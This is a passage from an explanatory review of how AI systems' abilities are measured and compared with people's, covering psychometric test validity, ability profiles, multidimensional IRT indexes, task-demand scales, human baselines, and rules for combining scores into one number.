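The difficult versions of a test also differed between people and most of the models. For each person and model, Haznitrama and colleagues ranked the versions of the box game and card sorting by performance. The rankings of two people typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, but the other eight models had correlations near zero or below. If a test measured the same ability in the same way in both groups, the versions that were harder for people should usually be harder for models too.

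### The case for separate tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new tests instead. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

A test made for people may not suit an AI system, for two reasons. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, so its factor loadings may not hold for a language model. The ability or trait it measures may also be the wrong one to look for in a model, because psychologists defined it by observing people with bodies and social lives.

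The main example is a personality test, in which people rate statements from 1 to 5. Suppose a model answers 4 to everything, including both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scoring reverses the second answer to 2, so the average is 3, close to a typical person's score for extraversion. A model can therefore seem to have a human personality because it agrees with every statement.

Studies of real models have found similar problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five personality traits found in people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did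 not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

This evidence is less damaging for ability tests, because a correct solution to a matrix puzzle is correct whatever process produced it, whereas a claim to be honest may be false. But without further evidence, we can't conclude that a system that solves the puzzle will also do well on the other tasks that people who are good at matrix puzzles tend to do well on. Sühr and colleagues agree that comparing a system's scores with people's can be informative, but they object to treating those scores as measurements of human traits.

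To check invariance properly, researchers would have to give the same tasks to many people and many models and compare the loadings. Scores from GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone aren't enough. Even with thousands of models, researchers would have to decide which ones make up a population, since many are near-copies, and whether one model counts as one test-taker, since telling a model to play a different character can change its answers.

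### Objections to a human catalogue

CHC theory is based on differences between people, and factor analysis can't detect an ability that hardly varies. Nearly all healthy adults can say what they did this morning, so scores on a test of this would correlate with almost nothing. A list of abilities based on human differences could therefore omit things that people find easy and machines can't do.

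Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this by adding tasks that most adults would find trivial, such as summarising a conversation from last week. They also give all ten domains equal weight, because abilities may be related differently in AI systems. Fluid reasoning, for example, strongly predicts people's performance on other tests but may not do so for AI, so they don't give it extra weight.

This answers the objection about weights but not the one about domains, which also come from correlations between people. GPT-5's working-memory score of 4 is made up of 2 out of 2 for text, zero for sound, 1 out of 4 for visual tasks and 1 out of 2 for tasks that mix formats. Its strengths seem to depend more on the format of the information than on the need to hold it in mind. The NeuroCognition results show a similar split. For models like these, a profile that separates text, images and sound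 might be more informative than one that gives working memory a single score.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, considers it a strength of the framework that psychologists developed CHC theory before anyone used it to judge AI. The review treats decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the scores as separate from the theory, and says researchers should disclose them. Hendrycks and colleagues publish their weights and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also cite Canivez and Youngstrom's criticism of CHC theory, but still call the theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition.

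Another objection is that a human test battery omits abilities that matter mainly in machines. Sühr and colleagues expect some useful traits of language models to have no human counterpart. Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in a web page might be one. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they set out to define human-level intelligence, not economic value, and that their list is not exhaustive. That is reasonable for a definition, but it means that a high AGI score would not be enough to show that a system is safe or useful in a particular job. The framework does cover hallucination, a weakness that is especially important in language models, and gives four points for avoiding it.

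Training data is a more practical problem. Human tests and their answers circulate online, and a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or not. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and they keep two sets of Raven's puzzles private. These precautions should help with simple memorisation, but they are less effective if a developer trains a model on thousands of puzzles of the same type. The model could then do well on new examples without being good at unfamiliar problems in general. That much practice would also invalidate the test for a person, but psychologists can usually assume it hasn't happened.

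The manual grading lets evaluators replace a contaminated test, but two graders could give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes another set of ten abilities, with systems scored against the results of a human sample.

### Jagged profiles and savant profiles

GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage can be compared to savant syndrome. In both cases, an outstanding skill can exist alongside a severe weakness, and an average describes neither the skill nor the weakness. A test battery can also fail to measure the skill, as the Wechsler tests did with Leslie Lemke's piano playing. Similarly, the AGI framework can't measure how far a system exceeds a well-educated adult in mathematics.

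Savants and GPT-5 have quite different strengths. Savants usually excel in a narrow area, such as calendar calculation or music, and many have difficulty with language. GPT-5's best domains are reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, which cover most of what schools teach. Peter, the autistic calendar calculator, could not solve everyday arithmetic problems, but GPT-5 got full marks for arithmetic, including problems of that kind. Many savants have built up an exceptional store of dates, facts or music over years, whereas GPT-5 scored zero for storing anything new.

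Savants are also exceptions in a population where people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. Psychologists can tell how unusual a savant's profile is because they have norms from thousands of other people. The AGI framework has no comparable norms for AI systems. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, probably because developers built them so that their weights don't normally change during use. A weakness that comes from a shared design is a reason to test for it in every model with that design, whereas a savant's weaknesses aren't evidence about what other people can do.

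## Rating AI systems and people on the same scales

To compare an AI system's ability profile with people's, researchers need a scale for each ability that covers both. They can rank the system within a sample of people, fit one statistical model to results from both, or rate every task by the abilities it demands.

### Percentiles for ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties and proposes giving an AI system a percentile for each. Burnell had earlier led the 2023 factor analysis of 29 language models.

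| Faculty | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Keeping track of information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking |
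| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and changing approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions within a particular domain |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding appropriately |

Problem solving and social cognition are composites, because they require several of the other faculties at once.

The list draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as tests of individual differences. So it can include abilities that nearly every adult has, such as recognising objects, which a catalogue based on correlations between people tends to leave out. Burnell and his colleagues try not to assume that a machine works like a brain. For example, they don't separate short-term from long-term memory, and ask only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They don't count speed as a faculty because it depends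 partly on hardware and network connections, though they recommend measuring it on every task. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, give speed a tenth of the total score.

The evaluators would start with a broad set of tasks, each aimed at one faculty. They would keep the tasks private so developers couldn't train on them, and have an independent group check the tasks and results. Each faculty would need several tasks in different formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

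A large sample of people would then do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and his colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The system's percentile for a faculty is the percentage of that sample it outperforms.

Suppose 1,000 adults take the tests, and the evaluators convert the results to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An invented AI system gets the scores below. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, because the system's answers vary between runs and the tasks are only a sample of those the evaluators could have used.

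| Faculty | Score | Percentile | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 112 | 79th | 61st to 91st |
| Metacognition | 97 | 42nd | 24th to 63rd |
| Memory | 70 | 2nd | 1st to 7th |

The system is clearly above the median in reasoning and clearly below it in memory, but its metacognition could be on either side. The same error of 4 points covers 39 percentile points in metacognition and only 6 in memory, because so many people score near the middle. The scores are therefore the best basis for judging whether the system reasons better than it monitors its own thinking. Its reasoning score is 15 points higher than its metacognition score, and measurement error alone would produce a gap of more than 11 points only 5% of the time.

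The human sample adds some error too. A percentile near the middle is uncertain by about 3 points either way with a sample of 1,000 people, and by about 18 points with a sample of 30, which is not unusual for an AI benchmark.

Neither margin covers the possibility that a "metacognition" task measures reading ability instead. More runs and more people would make the percentile more precise, but not a better measure of metacognition.

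Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is a more demanding standard than matching at least half of the human sample, which is how Burnell and his colleagues describe it. If the faculties correlate at 0.6, roughly as the broad abilities of CHC theory do, only about one adult in eight would be above the median in all ten. About one in 20,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten, so a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include no such person. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would be better than nearly everyone in the sample at each task, and its abilities would be much more even than any person's in the sample.

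Percentiles also stop being informative once a system beats everyone in the sample. A system slightly better than the best person and one far better both get 100. Most leading models may already beat everyone at arithmetic or general knowledge.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* profiles hypothetical systems because good private tests don't yet exist for many of the abilities it lists. When Google announced the paper in March 2026, it also launched a contest to fill the gaps, offering $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had a month to build their tests on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, where they could try them on leading models.

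The contest produced candidate tests, such as the Optimizer Benchmark for executive functions, which its creator describes in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026). Scores on a candidate test can be converted to percentiles only after a representative sample of adults has taken it under the same conditions, which is a much larger job than writing the tasks in a month.

### Why one axis can't fit both ARC-AGI and GPQA

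The percentile method works best when everyone takes the same tests. Item response theory can be used even when some results are missing, and Epoch AI uses it to put AI models on one index. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added human results to that index but had to leave out eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for many AI models.

The problem is clearest with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written for people with PhDs. Graduates in science and technology solve about 98% of ARC-AGI. On the hardest part of GPQA, people with, or studying for, a PhD in another field get about 22%, no better than guessing among four options. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern. For example, a hypothetical model might score 10% on ARC-AGI and 85% on GPQA.

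With a single axis, a test-taker scores above the midpoint only if their capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty.

1. The graduates do well on ARC-AGI and badly on GPQA. Their capability lies above the difficulty of ARC-AGI and below that of GPQA, so GPQA must be harder.
2. The AI model does well on GPQA and badly on ARC-AGI. Its capability lies above the difficulty of GPQA and below that of ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI must be harder.

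The two can't both be true, whatever capabilities and slopes are chosen. If a one-number index includes these people and this model, at least one of their scores will be badly wrong.

### The four-axis index

Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities instead of one. With four abilities, the model that the lab used in September 2026 can be written like this:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

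Each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities. The loadings, a₁ to a₄, are the weights of those abilities on a particular benchmark. They can't be negative, so more ability never lowers the expected score. The difficulty, d, is the level that the weighted abilities must reach for a score halfway between guessing and full marks. The guessing floor, g, is the score expected by chance, which is 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The rest of the formula is an S-curve that keeps scores between the floor and 1.

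Two abilities are enough to remove the contradiction. Suppose the ARC-like test has a loading of 2 on puzzle ability and 0 on everything else, while the GPQA-like test has a loading of 2 on science and a floor of 0.25. Both tests have a difficulty of 0.

| | Puzzle ability | Science ability | ARC-like test | GPQA-like test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 2 | −2 | 98% | 26% |
| AI model | −1 | 1 | 12% | 91% |

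The formula adds the weighted abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. On a benchmark with a loading of 1 on each ability and no guessing, both the person and the AI model would score 50%. If success required both abilities, as process overlap theory assumes for people, multiplying the S-curves for the two abilities would give the person about 10% and the AI model about 20%.

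The lab tried this multiplying version, but its calculations did not converge. A compromise between adding and multiplying worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. The additive version is therefore the one the lab could fit, which supports it less than clearly outperforming a working alternative would.

The human test-takers are nine groups, or tiers, rather than individuals. They range from average people to skilled generalists, experts in the relevant field, top performers and committees of experts, and two of the tiers are high-school students. A committee's result is usually its members' majority vote or combined answers.

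The estimates of four abilities per test-taker are based on very little data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so few scores, many sets of abilities and loadings fit the data equally well. When the lab ran the calculation repeatedly without further assumptions, the runs produced two different sets of axes.

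It therefore added two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least level with skilled generalists on every ability, and a committee is at least level with its members. The second is that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last, though the data can override this. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four axes. But the first assumption rules out an expert who is worse at puzzles than a bright generalist, which is the kind of unevenness a profile is supposed to be able to show.

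Four dimensions predicted left-out scores much better than one. The gain was about 1,000 points on the lab's measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 33, and the extra assumptions contributed only about a tenth of it. One dimension captures most of the differences between benchmark scores among AI models alone, but it is clearly not enough when the data also include people.

The lab named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most heavily on each. The comparison below is from the end of August 2026.

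| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above average people, around or below skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro (long practical tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
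| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ (older quizzes) | Below people |

The last row reflects missing data more than weak models. Developers stopped running the older quizzes around mid-2024, when most models already scored about 90%. Nobody has tested the current leading models on the quizzes that define this axis.

The science result needs almost as much care to interpret. Every AI model since 2023, including those that could not have done a competent experiment, scores above all the human tiers on the science axis. The benchmarks reward recall across a whole field, which is difficult even for specialists. On a chemistry test called WMDP, people with a PhD in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

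Four of the ten runs agreed with the other six on the axes but placed people differently on them. In those four runs, the best AI models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence, and they were about to overtake every human tier in agentic capabilities. Both versions fit the scores equally well. The six-to-four split doesn't mean the majority version is 60% likely to be right, because a run's result can depend on where it starts.

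The conclusion that AI models differ from people in kind as well as in level is therefore much better supported than any particular human rank. The lab's forecast that AI models will reach expert level in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 depends on both the majority placement and a steady trend. More human results on agentic tasks, where the tiers are based on a few measurements, would help settle the ranks more than further runs on the same data.

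### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Both percentiles and IRT scores depend on who else took the test. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating the tasks instead. Its method, ADeLe, has 18 scales running from 0, for a task that doesn't need an ability, to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person.

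On the knowledge scales, level 1 means primary-school knowledge and level 5 means graduate knowledge or beyond. Other scales describe each level in words, with examples. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without her knowledge may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. On a sample of questions, its agreement with the consensus ratings of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

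An AI system then answers the questions, and its profile takes a few steps:

1. Choose one ability, such as knowledge of natural science.
2. At each level of that ability, keep only the questions that demand no more than that level of anything else.
3. Work out the share of those questions that the system gets right at each level.
4. Fit an S-curve through the shares. The ability score is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

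Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science. It answered 62% of the test questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of difficulty levels. If the test repeated its level-5 questions 500 times, accuracy would fall below 40% while the ability score stayed at 4.3.

A profile on these scales can also explain a failure. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels below what the task demands. Comparing averages would suggest that it would succeed, because its average ability is well above the task's average demand.

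Among the 15 language models in the study, knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics, at picking out relevant information, and at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last ability. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the method, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

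In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks are claimed to measure with those they do measure. The best match was SciBench, a set of science problems, where two of the five abilities involved were both claimed and measured. Nine of the benchmarks had no ability that was both claimed and measured.

### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues also trained a predictor for each language model to estimate how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, based on the question's demand levels and how hard the answer was to guess. They evaluated each predictor by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen question the model got right as a likelier success than one the model got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

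| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks absent from the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

For entirely new benchmarks, the figure for the ADeLe ratings fell to 0.75. That is useful for deciding which questions a person should check, but many results will still be unexpected.

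Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is not an accuracy and was measured on familiar tasks. GPT-4o's AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85.

These predictions come from a predictor that learned directly from each language model's right and wrong answers, rather than from comparing an 18-number ability profile with a task. Their success is therefore better evidence for the demand ratings than for the profile. Six of the scales predicted about as well as all 18, so a shorter profile might be enough for prediction, even if the full one gives a clearer explanation of a failure.

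A failure can also lower the score for the wrong ability. Suppose a system scores 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science, and a question requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in science. The system will probably fail because of the science. But mathematics is the larger demand, so the failure counts against its mathematics score and is left out of the science calculation. This is most likely to happen to systems with very uneven abilities, for which a profile is most useful.

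The ADeLe scales have no upper limit, but none of the questions is rated above 5, and by 2026 at least one model had passed that level in every group of abilities. Scores above 5 are extrapolated from questions that the model mostly answers correctly. Measuring new models therefore still requires harder questions, although adding them would hardly change the existing scores of older models.

The ADeLe Team contrasts its approach with a set of scales that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published in 2025. For the OECD scales, experts assign each AI system a level directly. This is easier for policymakers to follow, but it provides no way to test the levels against new results.

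### Who counts as the human baseline

A level of 4 on an ADeLe scale describes a task but doesn't show how many people could do it. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to add that information for the world population. They object that most human baselines come from people who were easy to recruit, often students or crowd workers in rich Western countries.

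The researchers want a scale on which one person in B^L can do a level-L task. If B is 10, one person in 100 can do a level-2 task and one in 1,000 a level-3 task. To estimate B, they took questions with human results from school tests, reasoning tests and other sources, and asked language models to estimate how a random member of the world's population would do on them.

They found that B varied widely between abilities. It was about 5 for knowledge and 32 for the length of a task. Taken literally, these values mean that about one person in 700 could manage level 4 in knowledge, compared with one in a million for length. For comprehension, B was about 1, which would mean that people find the higher levels no harder than the lower ones. A system that scores 4 on every ADeLe scale could therefore have a very uneven profile compared with people. The exact values are uncertain because few test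 questions were at the highest levels.

The estimates for the world's population are even less certain. Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving a language model the results of one group, such as women or younger people, and asking it to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. Its estimates of success rates were off by an average of 3 or 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science.

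The TIMSS estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while a group's own unadjusted results correlated with the overall results at about 0.83. On this measure, the language models made the estimates worse. Extending the results to people who never take such tests must be harder still, and nobody has the data to check those estimates.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab made a more modest comparison, using 183 TIMSS questions for pupils aged 13 and 14. It defined a hypothetical good pupil who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of real pupils got right, and fails all the others. AI models overtook this pupil in 2023 or 2024 on every group of abilities the lab could compare. However, the hypothetical pupil finds questions hard in exactly the same order as the average class. Real pupils have their own strengths and weaknesses, so this baseline is smoother than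 any real pupil's profile.

GPQA shows how much the choice of people matters. An AI model that scores 75% is far above the 22% scored by PhD-level people from other fields. It is also above the average of about 70% that Romero and colleagues give for specialists, but below the 81% that specialists scored when they checked the questions. Whether the model is "better than an expert" therefore depends on which experts took the test. The 22% is also an awkward baseline, because the questions were deliberately selected from those that non-specialists had got wrong.

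A baseline can also describe a group whose combined performance no individual matches. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI, meaning that at least some of the people who tried each task solved it. The average test-taker solved about 60%. An AI model that scored 75% would be above the average person but below "humans", if that word means everyone's successes combined.

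Some of the human scores behind the four-axis index each come from one person. On difficult mathematics problems, the skilled generalist's score of 40% came from a computer-science student who didn't especially like mathematics, and the expert's score of 90% came from a university student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. With only one person at each level, we can't tell how much scores vary among generalists or among experts.

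No single baseline suits every purpose. A representative sample of adults is a sensible baseline for judging whether a system has ordinary human abilities. An employer who wants help with tax returns needs to know how the system compares with accountants working under their usual conditions. Reporting the full spread of scores within a stated group is nearly always more useful than the label "human level", because readers can see how many people in that group the system would beat.

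### Rating the model or the whole system

A person brings their own memory and habits to a test. An AI model runs inside a harness, the software that controls what it sees and which tools it can use. The same model can therefore get different scores with different harnesses.

In an invented example, an AI model plays a series of unfamiliar games and has to discover the rules of each one. It scores 60% with the standard harness that the evaluators use for every developer's models, and 95% with its own developer's harness, which is better at context management (controlling what information stays available to the model during a long session).

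If context management is the only important difference, the model lost most of those points with the standard harness because it lost track of earlier events. A profile should then count the loss against memory more than reasoning. A single score of 60% can't distinguish the two, but running the test both ways can, as it did when people played the box game with and without a record of their moves.

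*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends rating the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Results for the whole system would also be closer to what users get. Hendrycks and colleagues instead switched off external tools.

Burnell and his colleagues admit that rating whole systems has the odd consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone gives it better software. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet, a history quiz tests its searching instead of its memory. They suggest that people should at least have the same tools, so that the quiz tests searching for both. The comparison is then fair, but the profile should still list the quiz under searching rather than memory.

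Different settings of one model raise the same issue. Epoch AI publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark, while the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treats each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker. Taking the best scores can combine results that no single setting achieves, and the resulting profile would look more even than that of any setting a user could run.

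The invented game-playing model's 60% score is better for comparing it with other models, because all of them were run with the same software. The 95% score is more relevant to someone who will use the model with its developer's harness, but it could be a poor guide to performance on other work if that harness suits the games unusually well. Testing the model with both harnesses on unrelated long tasks would show whether the improvement carries over.

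## Turning a profile back into one number

An employer who can license only one AI system has to rank whole profiles. The ranking is clear when one profile dominates another, meaning it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. When each profile is higher on some ability, the ranking depends on how much each advantage counts.

### How often one profile dominates another

Suppose two people are chosen at random, their abilities are independent, and they never tie. The first person has a 1/2 chance of scoring higher on any single ability, and a (1/2)^k chance of scoring higher on all k. The second person has the same chance, so the probability that either dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^k, or 2^(1 − k). This is 1/2 for two abilities and 1/512 for ten.

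Dominance is more common when abilities correlate, because someone who scores higher on one then tends to score higher on the others. The table is for ten abilities whose scores are assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between every pair of abilities | Pairs of people in which one dominates |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 26% |
| 0.73 | 38% |

Even when abilities correlate at 0.73, the median correlation between AI benchmarks, in most pairs neither member is better at every ability. Measurement error also hides some of the cases where one member is. If one system is truly better at all ten abilities, each by one standard error of the difference, it will score higher on all ten only about 18% of the time.

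In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave the two models, GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, scoring higher in seven domains and the same in the other three. No non-negative weights can put GPT-4 ahead, and the two tie only if all the weight is on the three domains where they score the same. The size of GPT-5's lead still depends on the weights. It is 30 percentage points with equal weights, but it can be anything from 0 to 70, the lead when all the weight is on reasoning.

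Two leading models of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, are a more typical pair. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figures. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, against 57.9% for Astra. Astra led on one benchmark of business automation and one of scientific research tasks. Which model is better overall depends on how much weight each kind of work is given.

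### Arithmetic mean, geometric mean and minimum

A rule for combining scores is compensatory if a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, since a ten-point gain on one ability offsets a ten-point loss on any other. The minimum allows no compensation, because it uses only the lowest score in the profile.

The geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, is in between. Doubling one score cancels halving another, but no other score can make up for a zero. GPT-5 has one zero, for memory storage, and the table shows how much it affects the combined score.

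| GPT-5's memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0%, as published | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 1% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

The right rule depends on the work. A travel assistant that has to understand a spoken request, search timetables and remember the traveller's preferences will fail if any one of those abilities fails, so a low score in one should drag down its rating. An assistant that translates written contracts doesn't need to hear, so a zero for hearing shouldn't count against it. The geometric mean of all ten domains makes sense only for work that uses all ten.

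### Averaging over degrees of compensation

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one rule by averaging over many. The calculation uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, p:

score(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest domain score. The coherence score is the average of these means over all values of p from −1 to 1.

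| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The 58% comes from an earlier version of GPT-5's scores. With the current scores, which average 57%, the same method gives a coherence score of about 23%.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% here because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks so that the formula still works when p is negative. The size of this replacement value matters a good deal. If it were 1% of full marks, the coherence score on the current data would be about 36%.

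Fourati also imagines a successor that matches GPT-5 except for a 30% score in memory storage. On the current data, its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%. A strict rule is supposed to reward improvement in the weakest ability, but about two-fifths of the gain in coherence would come from the first percentage point of memory, and the framework's pass marks are far too coarse to distinguish 0% from 1%.

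Scores under strict rules also depend on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean inside the domain of on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score fell from 70% to 19% because the model scored zero on adapting to a changed rule, a skill worth only one of the domain's ten points. Fourati takes such falls as a sign that the published scores are inflated. But an evaluator who lists enough narrow skills will find a zero in a person as well as a model.

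The main argument for strictness is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs lasting memory. Many tasks do involve such dependence, but Fourati's supporting evidence, the positive manifold, doesn't establish it because it is a pattern across people. Someone with severe amnesia may store almost nothing new and still converse, read and solve puzzles, yet the geometric mean would rate that person at zero.

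As an outside check, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2 (10% to 18%, depending on the version). This is weak support because a percentage on a set of visual puzzles and an average of ten domain scores have no common unit, and the numbers would not have been close if a different value had replaced zero.

The measure is more useful alongside the ordinary mean, as Fourati recommends. A large gap between the two indicates that the profile is uneven, though a reader who has the ten scores can see that directly.

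### When a single number works well

One number is easy to remember and compare. It is also less noisy than the individual scores in the profile. If each of ten scores has an independent standard error of 5 points, their average has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The choice of weights matters less when abilities correlate strongly. Suppose one evaluator weights ten abilities equally and another gives half the weight to a single ability. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.73, the two composites correlate at 0.97. If every pair correlates at 0.1, the composites correlate at only 0.74, and the evaluators will often disagree about who is better. Strong correlations also explain why a plain average of benchmarks predicts a missing benchmark score fairly well.

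None of this helps with a gap that matters to a particular user. A system that scored 57% in every domain would have the same average as GPT-5. It would be much worse at mathematics but could remember something about a client from one week to the next.

### Scores without fixed units

Adding scores assumes that each point represents the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no current measure of AI justifies this assumption. Test scores are a fair guide to the order of abilities but a poor guide to the distances between them. For example, someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better.

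Item response theory doesn't remove the problem. On the curve behind Epoch AI's index, a model gains one unit by going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and two units by going from 50% to 88%. Those distances depend on the shape of the curve, and other shapes can fit the scores just as well.

Another popular scale is the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to the essay, if equal steps on that scale were equal steps in ability, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined.

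The essay concedes that a different curve would leave the broad picture from Epoch AI's index much the same. The objection is therefore stronger against claims about how fast AI is improving than against claims about which model is ahead. When profiles are averaged, though, even the order can change. Suppose system X scores 40% and 90% on two tests, and system Y scores 60% on both. X has the higher average, 65% to 60%. If an easier version of the second test raises X's score to 95% and Y's to 77%, Y is ahead, 68.5% to 67.5%, although neither system has changed.

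Each rule can withstand some changes to a scale but not others.

| Rule | Changes to one ability's scale that never alter the ranking |
| --- | --- |
| Dominance | Any change that keeps the scores in the same order |
| Arithmetic mean | Adding the same amount to every score |
| Geometric mean | Multiplying every score by the same positive amount |
| Minimum | None in general, because it compares levels across abilities |

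The geometric mean needs a scale with a true zero, which an IQ-style scale doesn't have. If we know only who did better on each ability, the only safe comparison is dominance, which ranks one profile above another when it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Some of the dispute over composites is about what the number should measure. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as a system's average performance over a stated distribution of tasks. They argue that measuring it doesn't require believing in a hidden ability behind the scores, and they reject the idea that one fixed set of tasks will always be representative.

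They illustrate this with engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another aims for generality and succeeds at all three, but this engineer's list of tasks included polo from the start. Somebody still has to decide which tasks go into the distribution and how often each appears, and those frequencies are weights.

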